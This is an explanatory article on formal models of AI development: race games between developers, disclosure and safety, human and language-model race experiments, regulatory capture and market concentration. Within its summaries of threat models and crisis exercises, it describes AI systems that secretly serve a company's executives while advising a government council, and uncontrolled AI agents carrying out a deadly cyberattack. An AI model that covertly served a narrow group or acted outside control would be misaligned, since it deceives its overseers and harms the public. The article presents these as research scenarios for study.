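# Models of power concentration, regulatory capture and government incentives in AI development

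## What the models describe and how they are built

Researchers build models of AI development to study who will control advanced AI, how rivalry affects how careful developers are, and whether regulators will serve the public or the firms they regulate. A model in this field is any explicit, simplified account of how actors behave and what results. It can be a set of equations, a computer program, a crisis exercise in which officials play parts, or a written scenario. Much of the underlying theory is older than the AI industry. Mathematicians at RAND, an American research organisation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, and George Stigler published his theory of how industries influence their regulators in 1971.

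### The actors and their assumed aims

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 to find links among about 9,700 organisations. They call one organisation upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work. A frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available, is downstream of the chip makers and upstream of the firms that build products on its models. Formal models include only a few of these actors and give each a simple aim.

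| Actor | Part in AI development | Aim that modellers usually assume |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Train the most capable models and sell access to them | Profit and the rewards of being first; safety work counts as a cost |
| Suppliers of chips and cloud computing, such as NVIDIA, TSMC and Amazon Web Services | Provide the hardware on which developers train and run models | Profit, including whatever a supplier can extract from buyers who have no alternative |
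| Investors | Finance developers and take stakes in them | Return on capital |
| Regulators | Write rules, inspect and punish | Public welfare in some models; in others, the agency's own budget and rewards |
| Governments | Fund, buy and restrict AI | Advantage over rival states, less the cost of shared dangers |
| Users | Adopt AI systems or decline them | The benefit of a system that works, without the harm of one that does not |

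The regulator's aim is the most disputed of these. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) analyses a game in which a regulator earns more when people adopt AI, for instance because taxes on AI sales fund it, and pays a cost whenever it enforces the rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends going further and examining incentives inside the agency. It draws on public choice economics, which treats officials, lobbyists and politicians as individuals with their own incentives and studies what regulation is likely to achieve, whatever its drafters intended.

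The models describe governments in less detail. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) treats each country as a single player that sets the pace for all its companies. Real organisations are also harder to separate than the table suggests. A cloud provider may train its own models, sell computing to a rival developer and hold shares in that rival. Cen and colleagues also describe circular financing, in which company A invests in B, B in C, and C in A, which can inflate the market value of all three. A game with two or three players leaves out these ties.

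### Four basic concepts

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it. Suppose a developer can save $2 million by skipping a round of tests, but doing so adds $5 million of expected harm, of which only $1 million would fall on the developer. Skipping the tests would leave the developer $1 million better off, but society as a whole, including the developer, $3 million worse off. A liability rule that made the developer pay for the whole $5 million would lead it to run the tests.

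Information asymmetry means that one party, here usually the firm, knows things that the other needs to decide well. For example, a customer might gain 4 from a safe AI product and lose 6 from an unsafe one, but be unable to tell them apart. If half the products on sale are safe, buying one brings an average loss of 1, so the customer buys nothing and even the developer that paid for safety loses the sale. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models this problem as a repeated game in which safe development has an extra cost for developers and monitoring has a cost for users. Regulation enters the game only through the payoffs, as a heavier or lighter punishment for unsafe products, and regulators are not players.

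A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Abraham and colleagues wrote their example for two countries pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically or militarily important work. The same arithmetic works for two firms that each choose careful or hasty development. The first to finish receives A and the other receives B. Firms that choose the same pace are equally likely to win, while a careful firm facing a hasty one wins with a probability x of less than one half. If either firm is hasty, both lose c, because the resulting system is more dangerous to everyone. If A = 10, B = 2, x = 1/4 and c = 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with Firm 1's first in each cell.

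| | Firm 2 careful | Firm 2 hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Firm 1 hasty** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Firm 1 earns more by being hasty, whatever Firm 2 does. If Firm 2 is careful, Firm 1 earns 7 by being hasty and 6 by being careful. If Firm 2 is hasty, Firm 1 earns 5 by being hasty and 3 by being careful. Firm 2 faces the same payoffs, so both firms are hasty and earn 5 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it contains an externality because a firm that switches from careful to hasty against a careful rival gains 1 and reduces the rival's earnings by 3.

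The result depends on the size of the danger relative to the prize. Hurrying against a careful rival changes a firm's payoff by (1/2 − x)(A − B) − c, which here is 2 − 1 = 1. If c rises from 1 to 3, the change becomes negative, so a firm with a careful rival prefers to be careful too, and mutual care becomes a Nash equilibrium. Mutual haste is still an equilibrium as well, because a firm facing a hasty rival suffers the loss c either way and improves its odds of winning by hurrying. This is a coordination game, in which each firm wants to match the other and the difficulty is trusting the other to choose care.

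In an evolutionary game, players copy strategies that earn more instead of calculating their best move, so they need no foresight. Suppose a large population of developers meet in random pairs, and a share h of them are hasty. With the payoffs in the table, a careful developer earns 6 − 3h on average and a hasty one 7 − 2h. Hasty developers always earn more, so haste spreads until every developer is hasty and earns 5. With c = 3, the averages are 6 − 5h and 5 − 2h, which are equal when h is one third. If fewer than a third of developers start out hasty, all eventually become careful, and if more than a third do, all become hasty.

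### Three outcomes that are easily confused

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines power as an actor's ability to bring about the results it wants, even when others resist. It defines power concentration as a state in which a few people or organisations can make decisions for many others who cannot check or remove them. It calls this concentration "extreme" only when AI enables a small group to acquire power, the group uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

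A market is concentrated when a few firms hold most of its sales or productive capacity. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated scores of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models in July 2026, 1,410 for cloud computing, and 8,100 for the advanced packaging that joins processors and memory into AI chips. The figure for models comes from a single platform that routes requests to different providers, so it is only a rough guide to the whole market. The score also depends on how the analyst defines the market. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that several competing models may all depend on the same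 cloud provider or chip supplier. A high score does not prove that a firm can dictate terms, since the firm may have won its customers by being efficient.

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from the regulated industry's influence on policymakers. A rule that the industry asked for is not capture if it also serves the public. Capture can occur without bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) summarises Stigler's argument that firms with a large stake in a rule have stronger reasons to influence it than consumers who each have a small one. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that information asymmetry between industry and regulators, which is pronounced in AI, makes capture more likely.

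Power concentration, market concentration and regulatory capture can each occur without the others. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar) describes a scenario in which developers train military AI systems to obey a head of state personally instead of the law. Such a ruler could seize power even if the systems came from a dozen competing suppliers and the AI industry did no lobbying. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that market scores the maximum of 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but ASML does not govern anyone, and states use export controls to decide where its machines may go. A trade association of several hundred small firms might capture a regulator by persuading it to adopt a licensing rule whose main effect is to keep newcomers out, even if no firm in the industry is large or holds power over the public at large.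 Much of the literature nevertheless concerns how one of these conditions can bring about another.

### Four kinds of model

The two-firm game above is a solved mathematical model, with stated assumptions and a derivation that anyone can check. It shows what the players will do if the payoffs are as assumed. It doesn't estimate how likely that outcome is in the world, and a small change in the assumptions may reverse the result. Abraham and colleagues assume that one hasty player creates all the danger and a second adds none, and they list this among the points that later work could change. If the loss were instead 1 when one firm hurries and 4 when both do, the bottom right cell of the table would fall to 2, 2. A firm facing a hasty rival would then prefer to be careful and earn 3, so the equilibrium would have one hasty firm and one careful one. Root (2026) works through a series of games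 in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and likewise concludes that adding cumulative shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) argue that existing models focus too much on winner-takes-all races, since open and proprietary AI models may continue to coexist. They also find that most models leave out users, whose willingness to adopt a system affects what developers gain by rushing it. Payoffs borrowed from other fields can also mislead. In climate policy models, all parties share the risk, but a failure of advanced AI may first harm its developer and the developer's customers. If so, rushing is less attractive to developers than models with fully shared losses suggest.

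Computer simulations and experiments let researchers study behaviour that they cannot derive from equations. Buscemi and colleagues took a game of users, developers and regulators that others had already analysed mathematically and had AI language models play the three parts. In the mathematical version, when users trust AI regardless of how well regulators perform, developers usually ignore the rules and regulators let them. This happens because the regulator gets the same benefit from adoption whether or not it enforces the rules, so enforcement only lowers its payoff unless the government rewards it for each offender it catches. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played the parts, however, users mostly declined to trust AI at all. When users could make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation, single-round games with GPT-4o moved towards trust, enforcement and safe development, but trust stayed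 low in games with Mistral Large, a French model.

The rules and payoffs were identical, so that difference came from the language models, both of which newer systems have since replaced. A simulation of this kind can show that a theoretical result is fragile, but it is weak evidence of what human regulators would do. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) uses the same method with a fourth group of players, commentators who can act as watchdogs over regulators. Other experiments study the behavior of AI systems themselves. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much a language model helps a user who seeks to shift power, and whether that help varies with the user's nationality or language. Its results show how the tested models behaved, but do not establish whether anyone would succeed in concentrating power with their help.

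In a role-played exercise, people with relevant experience respond to an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a two-hour exercise at RAND in which players acted as senior US national security officials. They learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and, a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out. Players chose to confront China if they blamed it for the attack, but to cooperate with it rapidly if they blamed a rogue AI. Girven counts 52 runs of nine such scenarios in RAND's programme, and more than 1,400 hours of play.

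Exercises are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter, because the players' questions reveal them. They cannot show how often outcomes would occur in practice, because the designers choose the crisis and the players may not be the people who would handle it. In three of the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe, most players were analysts and few were current or former officials.

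A written threat model describes step by step how a specified harm could come about and who or what would cause it. Hadshar's begins in 2029, when a fictional company automates AI research. The US government responds by placing all American AI development under a council, the company obtains three of its nine seats, and by 2035 the AI systems that draft and assess the council's proposals secretly serve the company's executives. Hadshar identifies three routes to such a result: seizing institutions, accumulating wealth, and interfering with the public's ability to understand events. She also describes forces that push the other way, such as continued commercial competition. Such an account can show that a path is coherent and where someone might block it. Vivid detail does not make the path more probable, and each added step is another thing that has to happen. The outcome also depends heavily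 on the premises. In the AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027", one American company has a dominant lead. The group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a different course of events, in which two rivals trail the leader by only a month.

Catastrophe-focused analysis starts from a disastrous outcome and traces the paths that could lead to it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider three outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They trace what would have to go wrong to reach each one, from the initial failure or misuse, through its spread, to the failure of every attempt to stop it or recover. They require separate evidence for each step and offer no overall probability. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a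 risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. They class power concentration as one of several risks arising from AI's place in society, and they treat racing between developers as worsening all the other risks. This kind of analysis covers a concentrated chip market only if it could contribute to disaster, whereas an economist may object to the same market because of the prices its customers pay.

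## How competition between developers erodes safety

In the two-firm game above, each developer can only be careful or hasty. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled any number of teams racing to create the first powerful AI, each deciding how much safety to give up for speed. Economists had modelled patent races since the 1970s, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) still draws on that work. The 2013 model added the risk that a careless winner could cause a disaster for everyone. Many later models of AI races extend it or dispute its assumptions.

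### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

The model gives each of n teams a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

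A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity, measured from 0 to 1. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The upper limit on capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that abandons all precautions gains one point of score. When μ is 10, that point seldom changes the winner. When μ is 0.5, a reckless team always beats a completely safe one.

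Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In one, no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. The team expects s if it wins and (1 − e)s if a rival wins, a difference of se, so the expected gain from the cut is εse/μ. The cut also makes the team's AI more likely to fail by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en).

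Suppose instead that each team knows its own capability, x, but not those of its rivals. It wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighing a small cut in safety in the same way gives se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s = x/K, where K = e(n − 1) + 1. More capable teams are safer because they can win without skimping on safety.

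If every team knows every team's capability, only the top two teams matter, separated by a capability gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worthwhile when s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e.

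In each case the probability of disaster is the average of 1 − s over all the possible winners.

| What the teams know | Safety in equilibrium (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
| Only their own | x/K, with K = e(n − 1) + 1 | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) if μ < K; otherwise Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e for the winner | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise add (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

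These examples use e = 1 and μ = 2. Two teams that know neither their own capability nor anyone else's choose s = 2/2 = 1, so there is no risk, while five such teams choose s = 2/5 and the probability of disaster is 0.60. When teams know only their own capability, K equals n, and the probability is 1 − 4/6 = 1/3 for two teams and 1 − 10/30 = 2/3 for five. When teams know everyone's capability, the probability is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 5/12 for two teams and 1 − 2/6 + 1/192, or about 0.67, for five. The table below adds the results for μ = 10, where capability matters far more than risk-taking.

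| What the teams know | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Only their own | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Everyone's | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.097 | 0.22 |

The teams themselves lose by racing. With e = 1, each team's expected payoff is 1/n times the probability of no disaster. Two teams with μ = 2 each expect 0.50 when they know nothing and 0.29 when they know everything.

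### Why information and extra teams raise the risk

A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, because its lower safety does harm only if it wins, and it probably won't. A team that learns it is strong can become more careful, but only up to complete safety. In the two-team example with μ = 2, both teams are already completely safe when they know neither team's capability, so learning their own can only reduce safety.

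Knowing the rival's capability creates a different danger, because a strong team may find another strong team close behind it. Suppose there are two teams and μ = 10. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes risks only when both teams' capabilities are below 2, which has a 4% probability. If each team knows both capabilities, the winner takes risks whenever the gap between them is below 1, which has a 19% probability.

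Extra teams raise the risk, for a reason that depends on what the teams know. When a team doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety improves its chance of winning by as much as before. But it now wins less often, so it has less to lose from an unsafe product. When all capabilities are public, extra teams shrink the average gap between the top two, which is μ/(n + 1) for n teams. With μ = 2, the gap falls from 2/3 for two teams to 1/3 for five.

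The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. With μ = 10, going from two teams to five reduces the probability of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. Each team now takes risks at any capability below 5 instead of 2, but a risky team can win only if all five teams fall below 5, which has a probability of about 3%. Most of those winners are only slightly below that level. With low μ, this protection disappears because every team is weak enough to take risks.

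Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors increase the danger, but through a different mechanism. In their model, firms divide resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed. The agreement between the two models makes the result more credible, although both assume a large reward for being first. Armstrong and colleagues infer that mergers between teams would usually reduce the danger, which is hard to reconcile with fears of concentrated power.

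### When disclosure calms a race

Armstrong and colleagues describe the effect of public knowledge as an information hazard, meaning that the spread of true information does harm. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that this result depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real research also involves luck, so a team slightly behind may still make the discovery first.

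They therefore made a lead raise the probability of winning without guaranteeing it. When two developers compete, the one whose score is higher by L wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mL)), where m measures decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m = 1, a 65% chance if m = 6 and a 99% chance if m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the paper, says decisiveness is high if progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods, and low if success depends on finding an unknown algorithm.

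In this model, disclosure leads rivals to cut safety to win if they learn they are close, but to compete less if they learn they are far apart, because the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that.

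The reversal occurs because teams react differently as luck becomes more important. Under public knowledge, close rivals cut safety because a tiny advantage could decide the race, so they quickly become more careful once that advantage matters less. Under private knowledge, a weak team does not know how far behind it is, so it increases its safety more slowly, and luck lets such risky teams win more often. When m is close to zero, cutting safety achieves almost nothing, so every team chooses complete safety.

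In the original model, disclosure can also help when enmity is below its maximum. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 0.78 when each team knows only its own capability and 0.67 when both capabilities are public. Complete ignorance is still the safest condition in that model, and Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that it is never more dangerous than private knowledge at any level of decisiveness. But a company can hardly avoid learning something about its own capability, so comparing private with public knowledge is more useful.

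Nobody has measured m for AI development. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to quantify, and they illustrate their argument with historical races between states, such as the American response to Sputnik. The figure of 6 was also calculated for one pair of values for enmity and μ. Their result undermines the general claim that openness about capabilities makes a race more dangerous, but it does not show whether disclosure would make the current AI race less dangerous.

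### How people played an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had people compete for money in a simulated AI race. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development simultaneously, then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk.

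Safe development added 1.0 to a player's progress and Unsafe development added 1.5. A player who chose Unsafe also immediately earned 2.4 points instead of 1 against a Safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine. The player with more progress then received a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared it.

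The winner could still lose all earnings from the race. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losing players faced no such risk and kept their points from the individual rounds.

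The researchers preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but the two groups chose Unsafe about equally often. From the second round on, the average share of Unsafe choices was 56.4% in the 90% group and 55.8% in the 60% group. After seeing early results, the researchers added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference was small to moderate, at 0.34 standard deviations from the 60% group and 0.32 from the 90% group. Participants' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles before the race, did not predict how they played.

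The prize helps explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, two players who always choose Safe share the prize and earn 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player faces a 10% chance of a setback but otherwise wins the whole prize, and expects about 99 points. In the terms of Emery-Xu and colleagues, this race is extremely decisive, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize.

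The paper's title refers to a pattern the researchers found while exploring the data after their main prediction had failed. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe next (p = 0.048). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. In a simpler analysis that did not separate these cases, race position had no clear effect. The claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore a hypothesis to test in another experiment.

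The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times higher after an opponent's Unsafe move than after a Safe one. Some of this association may reflect differences between pairs, since two players can fall into a risky pattern together. When the researchers allowed each pair to have its own starting tendency, the estimate became much smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

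The experiment shows that many people accept a substantial risk to their own winnings when racing a rival. It cannot show how much more safely people would act without competition, because every participant had a rival and competed under the same rules. The participants were also members of the public competing for small sums, without the regulators, colleagues or reputations that influence a company's decisions.

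### How language models played the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the race with AI language models as players in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). They compared 420 sequences of choices by seven models with the 340 human sequences. For each group of players, they also fitted a statistical model to predict the next choice from the state of the race, and calculated how much each piece of information contributed to the prediction.

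| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Most useful information for predicting the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in progress |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Unclear, because its choices followed the risk level almost exactly |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No single item |
| People | 56% | Opponent's last choice |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% | Maximum risk for two of them, opponent's last choice for the third |

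GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average rate of unsafe play as people but responded to different things. Claude Sonnet 5, like people, responded mainly to its opponent, but it chose Unsafe less than half as often as they did. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a model behaves like a person in this game.

People's choices also varied much more than those of any one model. The researchers grouped similar sequences of choices and found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the human players. Every sequence by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of these patterns, and in each of them both players chose Safe in the first round. Three mostly safe patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences.

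Some AI models reacted to the level of risk far more strongly than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. An evolutionary version of the game predicts similar behaviour, with Unsafe play falling from 99% at the lowest risk to 2% at the highest. GPT-5-nano, by contrast, chose Unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time at all three risk levels.

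The wording of the instructions had an even larger effect. When the researchers described a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

Models may also make choices without following the game correctly. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly identified the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. Larger models may do better, but plausible choices alone do not show that a model has understood the race.

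The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. These races are a weak test of the prediction that extra teams raise the risk, because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, and the researchers ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

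### If the winner does not take everything

At e = 1 there is a single prize, and losing teams get nothing even if the winner's AI is safe. At lower values of e, losers still benefit, for instance by keeping part of the market or receiving a share of the winner's profits. In the example with μ = 2 and two teams, halving e reduces the probability of disaster from 0.33 to 0.19 when each team knows only its own capability, and from 0.42 to 0.23 when each knows both teams' capabilities. With five teams that do not know any team's capability, the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.20.

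*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by AI firms to give away part of any extraordinary profits. In the model, this promise would reduce the danger if it narrowed the difference between winning and losing. Han, Leibo and colleagues point out that many AI products may continue to coexist, in which case a high value of e exaggerates the pressure to rush. A high value is more appropriate if the first very capable system would give its owner a lasting advantage over rivals.

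### If safety costs less speed

The model subtracts safety from capability one for one. If complete safety instead lowered a team's score by only a fifth of a point, multiplying all the scores by five would give back the original model with μ five times as large. A race with μ = 2 would become a race with μ = 10, and for two teams with public capabilities and e = 1, the probability of disaster would fall from 0.42 to about 0.10. If safety did not slow teams at all, every team would choose complete safety.

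Research that makes precautions cheaper therefore reduces risk in this model even if competition stays just as intense. Some precautions may also recover their cost. Sienicki and Sienicki note that legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems can alter the outcome of competition, and conclude that analysts need to establish competition's effect on safety in each setting. Developers have a reason to test their products if customers won't buy unreliable ones, but this reason is weaker for rare or delayed dangers that customers cannot observe.

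There is some evidence that developers face a conflict between speed and safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points to several prominent safety researchers who resigned from leading AI companies in 2024 because, in their view, release schedules were taking precedence over safety. Their accounts suggest that this conflict exists at those companies, but don't show how much a given precaution slows a developer down.

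Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also show that the conflict depends on how much a firm has to spend. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they put some of the extra resources into safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many.

### If the winner escapes part of the disaster

Armstrong and colleagues give every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster, including the team that caused it. This is reasonable for human extinction, but in a smaller disaster much of the harm may fall on outsiders while the developer keeps some of its gains. If the winner can keep a quarter of the prize after a disaster, it gains more from winning and loses less from failure. For two teams that know neither team's capability, with e = 1 and μ = 2, equilibrium safety then falls from 1 to 2/3 and the probability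 of disaster rises from 0 to 1/3. If the winner can keep half, neither team takes any precautions.

The original model also makes the winner the only source of danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness contribute too, for instance because both teams carry out risky tests during the race. If each team accounts for half of the danger in the same example, equilibrium safety falls from 1 to 1/2. Each team's precautions still slow it down, but they now protect it from only half of the danger.

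The risk of a shared disaster may not restrain firms, even when the disaster would destroy everything they hope to gain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical number of firms above which companies race even though they expect to lose on average from the arrival of AGI. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. If one firm could credibly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors would slow down too.

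Such a commitment can work only if firms are able to hold back, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues somebody always builds the AI. The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* analyses two players who can each build or pause, with nothing gained or lost if both pause. W is the value of winning safely and H is the harm of a catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is above W/(W + H), a player whose rival pauses prefers to pause too, so a mutual pause is a Nash equilibrium. This threshold is 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so this is a coordination game like the one in the previous section.

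*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic and disputes the common intuition that a large enough catastrophe will deter people from deploying AI too early. It argues that actors who see coming second as infinitely bad will abandon precautions to be first. The LessWrong post finds that its threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing is. The two claims are compatible, because the worse losing is, the riskier it is to pause without knowing what the rival will do. Suppose catastrophe has a 10% probability and is 19 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a player should pause when it is at least 47% confident that its rival will too. If losing is nine times as bad, the required confidence is 82%, and it approaches certainty as losing gets worse.

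*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines whether two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Safety research advances at a steady rate and sets the limit on how far AI can safely develop. Once the more advanced firm passes that limit, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Two equally advanced firms pause if they are slightly past the limit but race if they are far past it. The model assumes that each further step past the limit adds no more danger than the one before, and usually less, so firms that have already gone far have less reason to stop. A race remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI development.

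According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, hidden capabilities make an agreement to pause harder to sustain. Each firm needs to know that the other has stopped. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, secrecy can make teams safer by hiding how close a rival is.

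## Why AI development may concentrate in a few firms

The race models above mostly take the number of developers as given, although this affects how dangerous a race becomes. Economists try to explain the number of developers by what AI costs to build and what it can earn. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning one firm could supply every customer more cheaply than several firms. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead at the time. A year later, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reported fierce competition among several developers but still identified forces that could leave only a few.

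### Fixed costs and economies of scale

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once on a broad range of data and then adapts to many tasks. Korinek and Vipra divide its cost into three parts. Initial training is a large fixed cost, meaning that it does not depend on the number of customers. Adapting the model to a particular field, such as medicine, adds a smaller fixed cost. Running the model costs comparatively little each time a customer uses it. They cite one estimate that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and another that spending on computing for frontier systems had roughly tripled each year.

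Economies of scale exist when average cost falls as output grows. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and $50 per customer per year to run. The average cost is $150 per customer with 100 million customers and $70 with 500 million, so the larger developer can charge a price that would bankrupt the smaller one.

Economies of scope exist when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. A single model can edit text, plan holidays and check computer code. A developer that already has such a model can enter another field by paying only to adapt the model, while a specialist has to train its own or buy access from a developer.

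A developer's size matters less if running costs make up more of its total costs. The OECD's June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, notes that AI agents use far more tokens per task than earlier products did. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, and developers usually charge by the token. But large developers may also be able to run models more cheaply, so higher running costs do not necessarily remove the advantage of size.

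### How many developers can break even

Fixed costs limit the number of firms an industry can support. Suppose AI developers together earn a yearly margin M, which is their revenue minus the cost of running models for customers, and each must spend F a year to keep its models competitive. If n equal firms share the margin, each receives M/n and at least breaks even when n ≤ M/F. If, for illustration, M is $120 billion and F is $15 billion, at most eight firms can break even. A ninth would reduce each firm's share to about $13.3 billion, which is less than it spends.

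A growing market does not necessarily support more firms. If M doubles to $240 billion while F quadruples to $60 billion, the limit falls to four. Korinek and Vipra also describe both investment requirements and expected profits as rising, and they consider it unclear which will grow faster.

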